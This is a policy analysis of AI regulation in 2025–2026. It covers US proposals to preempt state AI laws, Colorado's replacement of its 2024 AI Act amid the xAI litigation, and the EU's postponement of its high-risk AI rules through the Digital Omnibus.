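The first is timing. Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large frontier developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its corresponding duties from that day. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements would be due by 28 August 2027, and developers would not need to have frameworks and auditors in place until 1 March 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked the sponsors to make sure that "state laws are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready", according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

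The second is that officials could only narrow the bill's coverage. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Commerce could not bring it under the federal rules, and a state might be unable to regulate it either.

The gap is clearest for incident reports. The bill defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as almost anyone who builds or owns an AI model, and its ban on state reporting rules covers incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. Read literally, the ban would stop a state from requiring a smaller developer to report a serious failure, even though the federal reporting duty would not apply to that developer. A court might read the ban more narrowly because its heading refers to frontier AI.

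The word "new" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the bill spares obligations states have already adopted. The sponsors evidently intend otherwise, because the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A developer and a state would probably end up in court over the word's meaning.

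The June draft would have protected employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations. The July version drops that protection and gives whistleblowers no way to report a breach of the new rules, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Section 9 also has no expiry date, unlike the preemption in the June draft.

### After the midterm elections

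Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own AI plan would probably replace the bipartisan deal. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, and the bill began to change before the new members took their seats.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would use floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

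A federal floor would solve the timing problem if it left state duties in force until the federal ones began. But somebody must decide which law is stricter, and that is not always clear. For example, federal law might require developers to report only major incidents, within three days, while a state requires them to report all incidents within 15 days. Neither law is clearly stricter, because the state law covers more incidents but the federal law sets a shorter deadline. A judge could reach different results by comparing the laws as a whole or duty by duty. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it was unclear which test she would choose.

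The July version was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless the outgoing Congress passes it by early January 2027. Keith reported that at a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### Is the patchwork real?

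Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the act for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

Some laws do conflict. Schruers pointed to laws that require a service to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it would need to do so. Differing definitions of an AI product also burden companies, especially small ones.

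The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws. The federal draft could borrow from three states' laws because they were already similar. Frontier safety laws also mostly exempt small companies. Utah's bill, for instance, applied its heaviest duties only to developers earning at least $500 million a year. A developer of that size might reasonably ask for a single reporting form, but states could agree on one without Congress cancelling their laws.

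CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. He expects about $561 billion of that to be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

The estimate therefore assumes that state laws slow adoption by a certain amount, that faster adoption raises productivity, and that higher productivity raises tax revenue. CCIA chose its own figures for adoption and productivity. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much, and the added revenue fell in proportion, the total would be about $320 billion. If state laws had no effect on adoption, it would be about $39 billion. Even a correct budget estimate would not show that preemption was worthwhile, because most of the harm to people the state laws would have protected doesn't appear in the federal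 budget.

The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Almost nine in ten of the bills did not become law, so the total is a poor guide to what companies must obey. The 131 laws are enough to justify some concern about conflicting duties, although the count doesn't show how many of them conflict or how many apply to the same company.

### Does regulation hand the race to China?

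The other main argument for preemption is about competition with rival countries. Trump's order describes a race with "adversaries for supremacy" in AI and claims that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. If a rival government gained a decisive military advantage from AI, the harm could be far greater than any harm a state law prevents.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that AI leads are short-lived, noting that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He doubts that a country should give up lasting safeguards for an advantage that may disappear within months. He also argues that clear rules can encourage investment, and that weaker safeguards make a country less secure because hostile groups can misuse AI more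 easily. If each government drops its rules for fear of the other, both countries end up in more danger.

His first point can also support the opposite conclusion, because in a close race even a small delay might decide who leads. His last point is stronger, but it supports coordination between governments, and California cannot negotiate limits with the Chinese government. So his essay is a better argument against abandoning safeguards than for leaving them to the states.

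Whether a state law slows the leading AI companies depends on what it requires. The developers that the FRONTIER Act calls "large" spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. If a state audit cost $10 million a year, that would be at most about 3 percent of a large developer's AI spending, and at most 0.3 percent for the "very large" developers, who spend at least ten times as much. A requirement that delayed a model's release by several months would matter much more, but companies can publish a safety plan or report an incident without delaying a release. Broad laws on how hospitals or employers use AI could slow adoption more, but the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave states free to pass them.

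Federal decisions about chips probably affect the race more directly. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. The administration may have had good commercial reasons, but its approvals are hard to reconcile with the claim that state disclosure laws would do the country too much harm.

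### What would replace the state laws?

The case against preemption is strongest when Congress offers no federal rules in return, as in the 2025 moratorium. It would have removed state requirements for a decade on the hope that a later Congress would write federal ones. Congress has blocked state law on a new technology this way before, in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years. Congress kept extending the ban until it made it permanent in 2016. Unlike a blocked tax, a blocked safety law needs a federal replacement if the danger remains.

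States can also respond to new problems faster. Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy" and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But states can also pass bad laws quickly, and one state cannot easily investigate an incident that affects all fifty. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud under state control. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility similarly. Fiefia's own Utah bill, however, would have regulated some of the same catastrophic risks.

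Butler proposed that Congress adopt the strongest protections that states have already tried and let courts resolve any remaining direct conflicts. Companies might then have little reason to fear differences between states, because federal law would already require as much as the strictest state does. Schruers said that preemption is "not really an objective" for its own sake and that the industry wants one consistent national approach. Butler's plan would provide much of that consistency.

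## Why did Colorado's AI Act never apply?

Colorado's own legislature, not Congress or a court, cancelled the state's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205. It postponed the Act once and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a law that gives people explanations of automated decisions but no longer makes companies check their systems for discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the Act in court at the time, but the draft behind the new law was older than the lawsuit.

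### Signed with reservations

The Act targeted *algorithmic discrimination*, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or sex. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters, according to Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*. It required both the *developers* who build or sell such systems and the *deployers* who use them, such as employers and banks, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that took specified steps, such as giving deployers certain information, would be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

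The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Industry groups urged Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, to reject it. He signed it on 17 May 2024. However, he worried that it could stifle innovation and asked the sponsors to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect", The Hill reported. He also told industry leaders and others to use the time before it applied to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Consumer Reports also wanted the law changed in that period, but to strengthen it.

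Legislators failed to agree on changes at a special session in August 2025. They instead moved the application date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). A working group that Polis had convened then spent months on a replacement and released its draft in March 2026.

The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, reached the Senate on 1 May. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and one of its sponsors, said it was "98%" the working group's proposal but not the bill he had hoped for (Colorado Politics, *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2026). The legislature's analysts published a cost estimate on 4 May, with nine days of the session left, and marked it as preliminary "due to time constraints" (Armstrong and Vivek, *SB 26-189 Fiscal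 Note*, 2026). By 9 May both chambers had passed the bill by wide margins, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

### The constitutional claims

xAI had sued on 9 April. It argued that the Act violated the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, and denied companies due process and equal protection, according to National Law Review (2026).

The First Amendment claim was about *compelled speech*, in which the government forces someone to express a message. xAI argued that an AI model is protected expression, and that the Act would make developers change their models' outputs to fit views the state preferred. This argument is easier to make for a chatbot that answers political questions than for software that scores job applicants. A state can already forbid an employer to reject an applicant because of her race, even though the rejection is expressed in words.

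The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with an equal protection claim. It argued that the state could not require companies to prevent *disparate impact* they had not intended. A hiring tool would have a disparate impact if, for example, it marked applicants down for career gaps and so rejected 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men, without ever recording anyone's sex. The department also objected that the Act exempted some forms of discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

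The department's argument depends on how a company would fix the tool. Adding points to every woman's score would treat individuals differently because of their sex, while no longer penalising career gaps would apply the same rule to everybody. A court would have had to decide whether the Act pushed companies toward fixes like adding points.

Only xAI made the interstate commerce claim. The Justice Department's complaint did not mention effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The department's press statement also did not mention the task force that Executive Order 14365 had created to challenge state AI laws, although the law firm thought the order could well be behind the intervention.

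No court has ruled on any of these claims.

### An agreement not to enforce

On the day the Justice Department joined the case, xAI and Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser asked the court to pause it. Weiser said in their joint motion that he did not intend to enforce the Act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing the rules, according to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). Federal magistrate judge Cyrus Chung approved a revised version of the agreement on 27 April.

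Some press accounts, such as NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), made the order sound like a defeat for the state. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) called it a temporary restraining order, which xAI could normally have obtained only by showing that it was likely to win. Colorado Politics described a "14-day stay", but the fourteen days begin only when the court rules on an injunction request that xAI had not yet made. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) described the order correctly.

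Chung used the test for pausing a lawsuit, which concerns the burden on the parties, the convenience of the court and the interests of other people. He did not discuss the Constitution in his two-page order. He wrote that a pause "does not negatively impact nonparties" but did not explain why. Those nonparties included the job applicants and borrowers the Act was supposed to protect.

It was sensible for Weiser to agree, because the legislature was about to rewrite the Act and defending a law that might disappear within weeks would have wasted public money. But that justified a pause only until the legislature voted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado also barred him from enforcing a replacement that no legislator had yet introduced, and the protection covers every company, including those that never sued.

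The order also permanently bars the state from punishing violations committed during the period it covers, even if the state wins. If the court ruled for the state on 1 March 2027, for example, Weiser's office could not punish a company for ignoring the new law between 1 January and 15 March.

This makes agreed non-enforcement an unusually easy way to hold back a law, because the company doesn't have to prove the law invalid, the official doesn't have to defend it, and legislators don't have to vote. A narrower agreement could have covered only the 2024 Act, or set a fixed end date.

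### What the legislature kept and dropped

Jones Walker called an earlier draft of the replacement "the clearest case study in global AI regulatory retrenchment" and concluded that the final law confirmed this. The table compares the 2024 Act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
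| Impact assessments | Deployers must complete one every year | None |
| Risk programme | Deployers must have one | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Companies must report discrimination within 90 days | None |
| Notice | Deployers must tell people before using AI in a decision about them | The same, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | Required after an adverse decision | Required within 30 days of an adverse decision |
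| Human review | People can appeal an adverse decision | People can ask for human review, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a 60-day cure period for some violations until 2030 |
| Application date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under the before-and-after test, the replacement law covers roughly the same people and companies, except that legal services are no longer on the list of covered decisions. Its duties are much narrower, and its effective date is eleven months later than the original one. The attorney general is still in charge of enforcement, but a company that breaks the law by mistake can often avoid a penalty by fixing the problem. Because of the court order, the attorney general cannot yet enforce the replacement, so Colorado's case includes all four outcomes.

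One change, however, may extend the law to some decisions that the old Act would have missed. The old Act applied only if AI was a substantial factor in a decision, while the new one applies if the AI's output affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor.

### Gutted or made workable?

Under the new law, every woman rejected by the hiring tool that penalises career gaps can get a letter that accurately gives her career gap as a reason. None of those letters would show that the tool rejects women more often than men. Someone would have to compare the results for all applicants to see that, and the old Act's yearly assessments could have provided that kind of check.

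Deployers must keep records for three years, so the attorney general could look for such a pattern himself. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work in 2026–27, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week.

Supporters of the new law can reply that discrimination is still illegal. Victims can sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and the new law voids contracts that make a developer pay for a deployer's discrimination, or the reverse. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the law now focuses on the outcomes of AI systems instead of the technology.

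The new duties are also easier to check. An investigator can find out whether a bank sent a letter within 30 days, but would probably have to argue with the bank for months about whether its precautions were reasonable. Some of the praise for the rewrite came from outside business. Colorado Politics counted Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's federation of trade unions, among those who saw reasons for optimism.

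Both descriptions are partly right. The legislature kept most of the individual rights the old Act would have given people, and these may prove more useful in their new form. But "gutted" is the more accurate word for what happened to the Act's main purpose, preventing discrimination, because the legislature removed the duties that would have made companies look for it.

### What caused the repeal?

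The lawsuit had little effect on the content of the new law, because the working group had released its draft before xAI sued. The suit may have made legislators more eager to finish, but they already had a deadline because the Act was due to apply on 30 June.

Federal pressure is harder to rule out. President Trump signed his executive order in December 2025, probably while the group was still working, so its members may well have wanted a law that the Justice Department would not challenge. But Polis had asked for changes nineteen months before the order, and legislators had already postponed the Act.

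Industry groups opposed the Act from the start, and investors liked the new bill. Adam Burrows of Range Ventures, a venture capital firm, called it "a massive improvement", although he wanted the cure period to be permanent so that future start-ups could use it. This shows that business got much of what it wanted, but not how much of the draft business wrote or whether Polis would have asked for the same changes anyway.

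Critics also called the Act impractical, and some of its wording probably needed work. An earlier bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as a use of AI that violates an existing anti-discrimination law. That would have given companies a more familiar standard while keeping the duty of care. Problems with the wording help explain why the legislature rewrote the Act, but not why it dropped the assessments, risk programmes and reports.

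The governor's doubts are the best-supported explanation. He invited a rewrite on the day he signed the Act, and the group he convened produced nearly all of the replacement. But the Act could be replaced before anyone had to follow it only because it had been delayed. If it had applied from 1 February 2026, as first planned, companies would already have been complying when the group released its draft in March, and legislators would have had some evidence of how well it worked.

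### Rules without enforcement

The new law leaves Weiser to clarify when AI "materially influences" a decision. His draft rules of August 2026 reopened part of the argument by proposing two tests (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). Suppose a manager looks at an AI score for each candidate, interviews all of them, and promotes the one with the highest score. Under the broader test, the law would apply unless the score had only a trivial effect. Under the narrower one, it might not apply if the interviews mattered significantly more than the score. The narrower test would have brought back something close to the old Act's "substantial factor" threshold.

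The interim draft of 6 October would presume that a promotion tool's scores had influenced the decision even if the manager had interviewed every candidate and read their files, according to National Law Review. The employer could try to prove otherwise.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that the department received hundreds of comments and that people at the 26 October hearing disagreed about this presumption, what counts as a meaningful human review, and whether companies had enough time to prepare. The attorney general can skip the cure period if a company breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted to limit these exceptions, and Crenshaw asked the attorney general to apply them only to systemic or uncorrected violations.

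The department adopted the final rules on 19 November. A company that refuses a human review as too costly or impractical must support the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also cover debt collection and loan servicing. The law can cover employers when a manager makes the final choice from an AI ranking, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains. The rules therefore made the new law more demanding than its text alone suggests, but they could not restore the duties the legislature had removed.

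The rules take effect twenty days after publication. xAI has 28 days from their adoption to request an injunction, so its deadline is 17 December if the count began on 19 November. Its case may be weaker than before because the new law contains neither the duty to prevent discrimination nor the diversity exemption. Courts also tend to accept requirements to disclose plain facts more readily than requirements to express an opinion.

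Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI might not file its request at all. That would not automatically free the attorney general to enforce the law, because the order ties the end of its protection to a ruling on that request. The order doesn't specify what happens if xAI never files, so he would probably have to ask the court to lift it first.

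## Why did the European Union postpone its rules for high-risk AI?

The European Union postponed its high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards needed to apply them were late. It kept most of the duties and moved the dates, whereas Colorado dropped its main duties. By mid-2026 there were good reasons for a delay, but the EU's own institutions had helped create them. The European Commission had not used its power to write substitutes for the missing standards, and many governments had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

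### Duties without details

The AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. *Providers*, the companies that develop these systems, must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

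The Act states these duties in general terms. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) say the Act leaves the technical detail largely to harmonised standards. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by the end of April 2025. The bodies missed that date, and Deckenbrunnen and colleagues found that the standards needed to put the Act into practice were still not in place.

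Many companies said they could not comply without the standards, which was an exaggeration for most Annex III systems. A company that sells hiring software, for example, can design its own tests, assess its own system and declare that it complies. But without a standard, it may spend money on tests that regulators later reject.

Companies that sell face-recognition systems had a stronger case. They may assess their own systems only if they follow harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise they need a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. A company that could find neither a standard nor an assessor would have had no lawful way to bring a new system to market.

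### The fallback that the Commission did not use

The Act includes a fallback in case standards are late. Article 41 lets the Commission write *common specifications*, which give companies the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. The Commission can do this if, for instance, the standards bodies miss their deadline and it doesn't expect a suitable standard within a reasonable time.

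But Article 41 allows the Commission to write specifications without requiring it to, and sets no deadline. The Commission would also have needed technical expertise that the standards bodies were already struggling to assemble, and the support of a committee of national representatives. It must repeal a specification once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements, so companies might have had to adapt their systems twice. These were good reasons to wait in early 2025, when the standards seemed months away, but they became weaker as the application date approached.

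The Commission was also late with its own guidance. The Act gave it until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems count as high-risk, and Digital Watch's *EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure* noted that the Commission had missed a deadline on high-risk AI.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late arrival of "standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" as a reason for the delay. Only the Commission could have adopted the common specifications.

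### Governments missed their deadline

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise compliance with the Act. Denmark passed the necessary law that May, but Germany, the EU's largest economy, had not done so by the deadline. Several other governments were also late.

The governments' lateness affected companies directly, because national authorities approve the notified bodies. It also became an official reason for the postponement. The governments that had missed the deadline then voted on the postponement in the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the member states and adopts laws jointly with the European Parliament.

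The Omnibus also gave governments more time to set up *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The original deadline was August 2026. The new one is 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### The campaign to stop the clock

In June 2025 the European branch of the technology trade group CCIA called for a pause, as did Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson. On 3 July, leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause.

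The Commission's position changed over the following months. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, suggested pausing the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. That month the Commission also asked for evidence on how to simplify its digital laws. It received 513 responses by 14 October and published its proposal on 19 November, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

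In that consultation, several business representatives asked for the high-risk rules to apply later, while NGOs and private citizens saw no need for a delay. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized companies asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance more than for legal changes. However, the trade group SMEunited later wanted the duties to wait for standards.

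### A moving date or a fixed one

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start after it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready. Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead.

| | Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Original date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
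| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay | 16 months | 12 months |

The fixed dates are the latest that the Commission's proposal allowed. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that enough support was available, the proposed duties for hiring software would have applied from 1 April 2027, eight months before the fixed date. Those for medical devices would have applied from 1 October 2027, ten months before their fixed date.

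A fixed date is easier for companies to plan for. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that the proposal left them with a "moving target" because the Commission could have started the countdown at any time. They would then have had six months to finish work that might take a year.

The proposal would also have made the start of the duties depend on the people writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. Some of those employers would have gained from a late standard. Standards bodies need these members' expertise, however, and the finding does not show that anyone worked slowly on purpose.

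According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a change of timetable might be justified but warned against making the core duties depend too heavily on the standards. Fixed dates remove that dependence from the law, but they do not ensure that the standards will be ready. The final regulation states that the Commission should have support ready in time, but only in a *recital*, a passage that explains a law without creating any duty. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies can make the same argument for another delay.

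### Some systems will escape for longer

The postponement can exempt a system from the high-risk duties well after December 2027, because under the AI Act they generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the duties began. A system loses this exemption if its provider later makes a significant change to its design. Systems for public authorities are an exception, because the original Act required their providers to comply by August 2030.

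Under the European Union's amending regulation, this exemption lets a provider keep selling a type and model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, if it lawfully sold at least one unit before then.

A company that launches a job-applicant screening program in November 2027 could sell it unchanged to thousands of private employers in 2029 without ever doing the checks that the Act requires. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to comply from its launch. The delay therefore adds 16 months of new products to the exempt group.

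How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their products. A provider that replaces the model behind its screening program every year would probably lose the exemption soon, while one that sells a simple scoring formula might keep it for a long time.

### What changed before the final vote

Parliament and the Council reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). They accepted a long delay but rejected or softened several of the Commission's other proposals:

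- The Commission wanted providers to stop registering systems that they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, even though the systems were for a use listed in Annex III. The final law keeps the registration and asks for less information.
- It wanted to let companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, whenever this was necessary for detecting bias. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) reports that the negotiators restored a test of strict necessity.
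- It wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff with a duty on governments to encourage training. Companies kept a weaker duty of their own.

Registration matters because a provider that wrongly decides its system is low-risk avoids most of the Act's requirements. Without a public entry, a regulator or journalist might never learn that the system exists. Civil society groups, doctors and the data protection authorities had all asked to keep the registration requirement.

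Manufacturers gained more from the negotiations. In March 2026 several business organisations had asked legislators to regulate AI in products through the existing law for each sector. The final law does this for machinery, so the AI Act largely no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It can also lift particular AI Act duties for other products, such as toys, where sector law already gives at least the same protection.

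The law also narrows the definition of a *safety component*, one of the tests for high-risk AI in products. The definition would now usually exclude software that shortens waiting times for a lift, unless a failure could endanger somebody, but it would still cover software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger.

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that 35 of the 46 Greens who voted supported it, while 31 of the 57 votes against came from the Left group. Three groups to the right of the centre-right European People's Party accounted for 135 of the abstentions.

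The result is a poor measure of support for the delay itself. The same package banned "nudification" tools after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Rejecting the package would have meant voting against the ban and letting the high-risk duties begin seven weeks later with no standards in place. The approaching deadline made the Omnibus nearly as hard to reject as a must-pass bill in Congress.

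The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, just before the Annex III duties would have applied.

### What stayed on schedule and what the EU added

The duties for general-purpose AI models, which had applied since August 2025, did not change. The Commission's power to enforce them, including with fines, still began on 2 August 2026. Most transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to an AI system and labeling deepfakes, also kept that date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers of generative AI systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output, a delay of four months instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

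The two new bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of a person without consent. A provider that never intended its system for that purpose can still violate the bans if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions.

The Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now has sole authority over many AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and it supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover.

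These powers will restrain companies only if the Office has enough staff. The European Commission estimated that the tasks in its proposal would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill with existing employees. Under the final law, the Commission should provide adequate resources, but the EU's ordinary budget process determines the amount. The Office is also not legally independent of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the countries where many of the largest AI companies are based.

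### Did lobbying or Washington cause the delay?

Companies lobbied for the postponement. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, about a third more than in 2023. That total covers every EU digital policy, so it doesn't show how much companies spent on the AI Act or what that spending achieved.

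Industry groups got only part of what they asked for. CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the final law contains both. But the Commission had already proposed those dates as the latest possible ones, and there were reasons apart from this request to prefer a fixed date. CCIA Europe also wanted a year for the marking duty and got four months. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, asked unsuccessfully for the high-risk duties to wait until a year after the standards were in place, which could have meant an open-ended delay.

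The executives who signed the July letter wanted a two-year delay for all the main duties. They got 16 months for one group of high-risk systems, 12 months for the other, and no delay for general-purpose models. This outcome fits Sam Peltzman's argument that politicians rarely give one interest everything it wants, and it is far from proof of regulatory capture.

The United States also applied pressure. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules, but the Commission had already published its proposal.

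The content of the Omnibus suggests that American pressure influenced the changes less than the missing standards and European companies' complaints did. The EU kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, although they fall most heavily on American developers such as OpenAI and Google, and it strengthened the office that supervises those companies. The clearest exemption went to machinery, a major European industry. American threats may still have made the Commission keener to show that it was simplifying its rules.

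### Was the delay justified?

The European Commission argued that starting the duties without standards, assessors or authorities would raise costs and slow innovation. It also promised that the changes would not lower protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, because they left the high-risk requirements intact. But those requirements will not protect people whom the systems judge before they take effect. For example, a duty that begins in December 2027 will not help a job applicant whom a biased program rejects earlier that year.

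BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, objected to the delay and said that the digital omnibus proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Other campaigners had urged the Commission not to reopen the AI Act at all, because they feared that a technical correction would give opponents a chance to weaken other parts of the law. The attempt to end registration justified their concern, although Parliament and the Council stopped it.

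The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, a formal comparison of a proposal's options and effects. It said that the amendments were technical and that it had no options it could meaningfully compare. But for the timetable alone, it could have compared a moving date, a fixed date, a shorter delay, and a delay only for systems that needed an outside assessor. Parliament and the Council later chose a different option from the Commission's.

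The available estimates do not show whether the delay was worthwhile. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission expected the AI amendments to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The new high-risk timetable accounted for between €68 million and €204 million of this, less than half even at the upper end. The largest saving, €222.75 million, was expected from ending companies' duty to train staff, which the final law kept in a weaker form. None of these figures accounts for the harm that high-risk systems may cause people during the delay.

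By the summer of 2026, a short postponement was probably better than applying rules that some companies had no practical way to follow. The evidence for a uniform 16-month delay is much weaker. Most providers of Annex III systems could assess their own systems, and the EU could have applied the simpler duties, such as keeping records, on the original date.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

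The EU cancelled a related proposal, the AI Liability Directive, before adopting it. The directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, it could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

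Suppose a woman proves that a lender's software refused her a loan and that the software's provider had broken the AI Act's rules on training data. She would normally also have to prove that the bad data led to the refusal, which is difficult without access to the software. Under the directive, the court could have presumed that link.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it, and formally withdrew it later that year. The announcement came in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, so some people suspected American pressure. The Commission denied this. The proposal had already been in difficulty for some time, and several governments were sceptical of it. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, wanted to continue.

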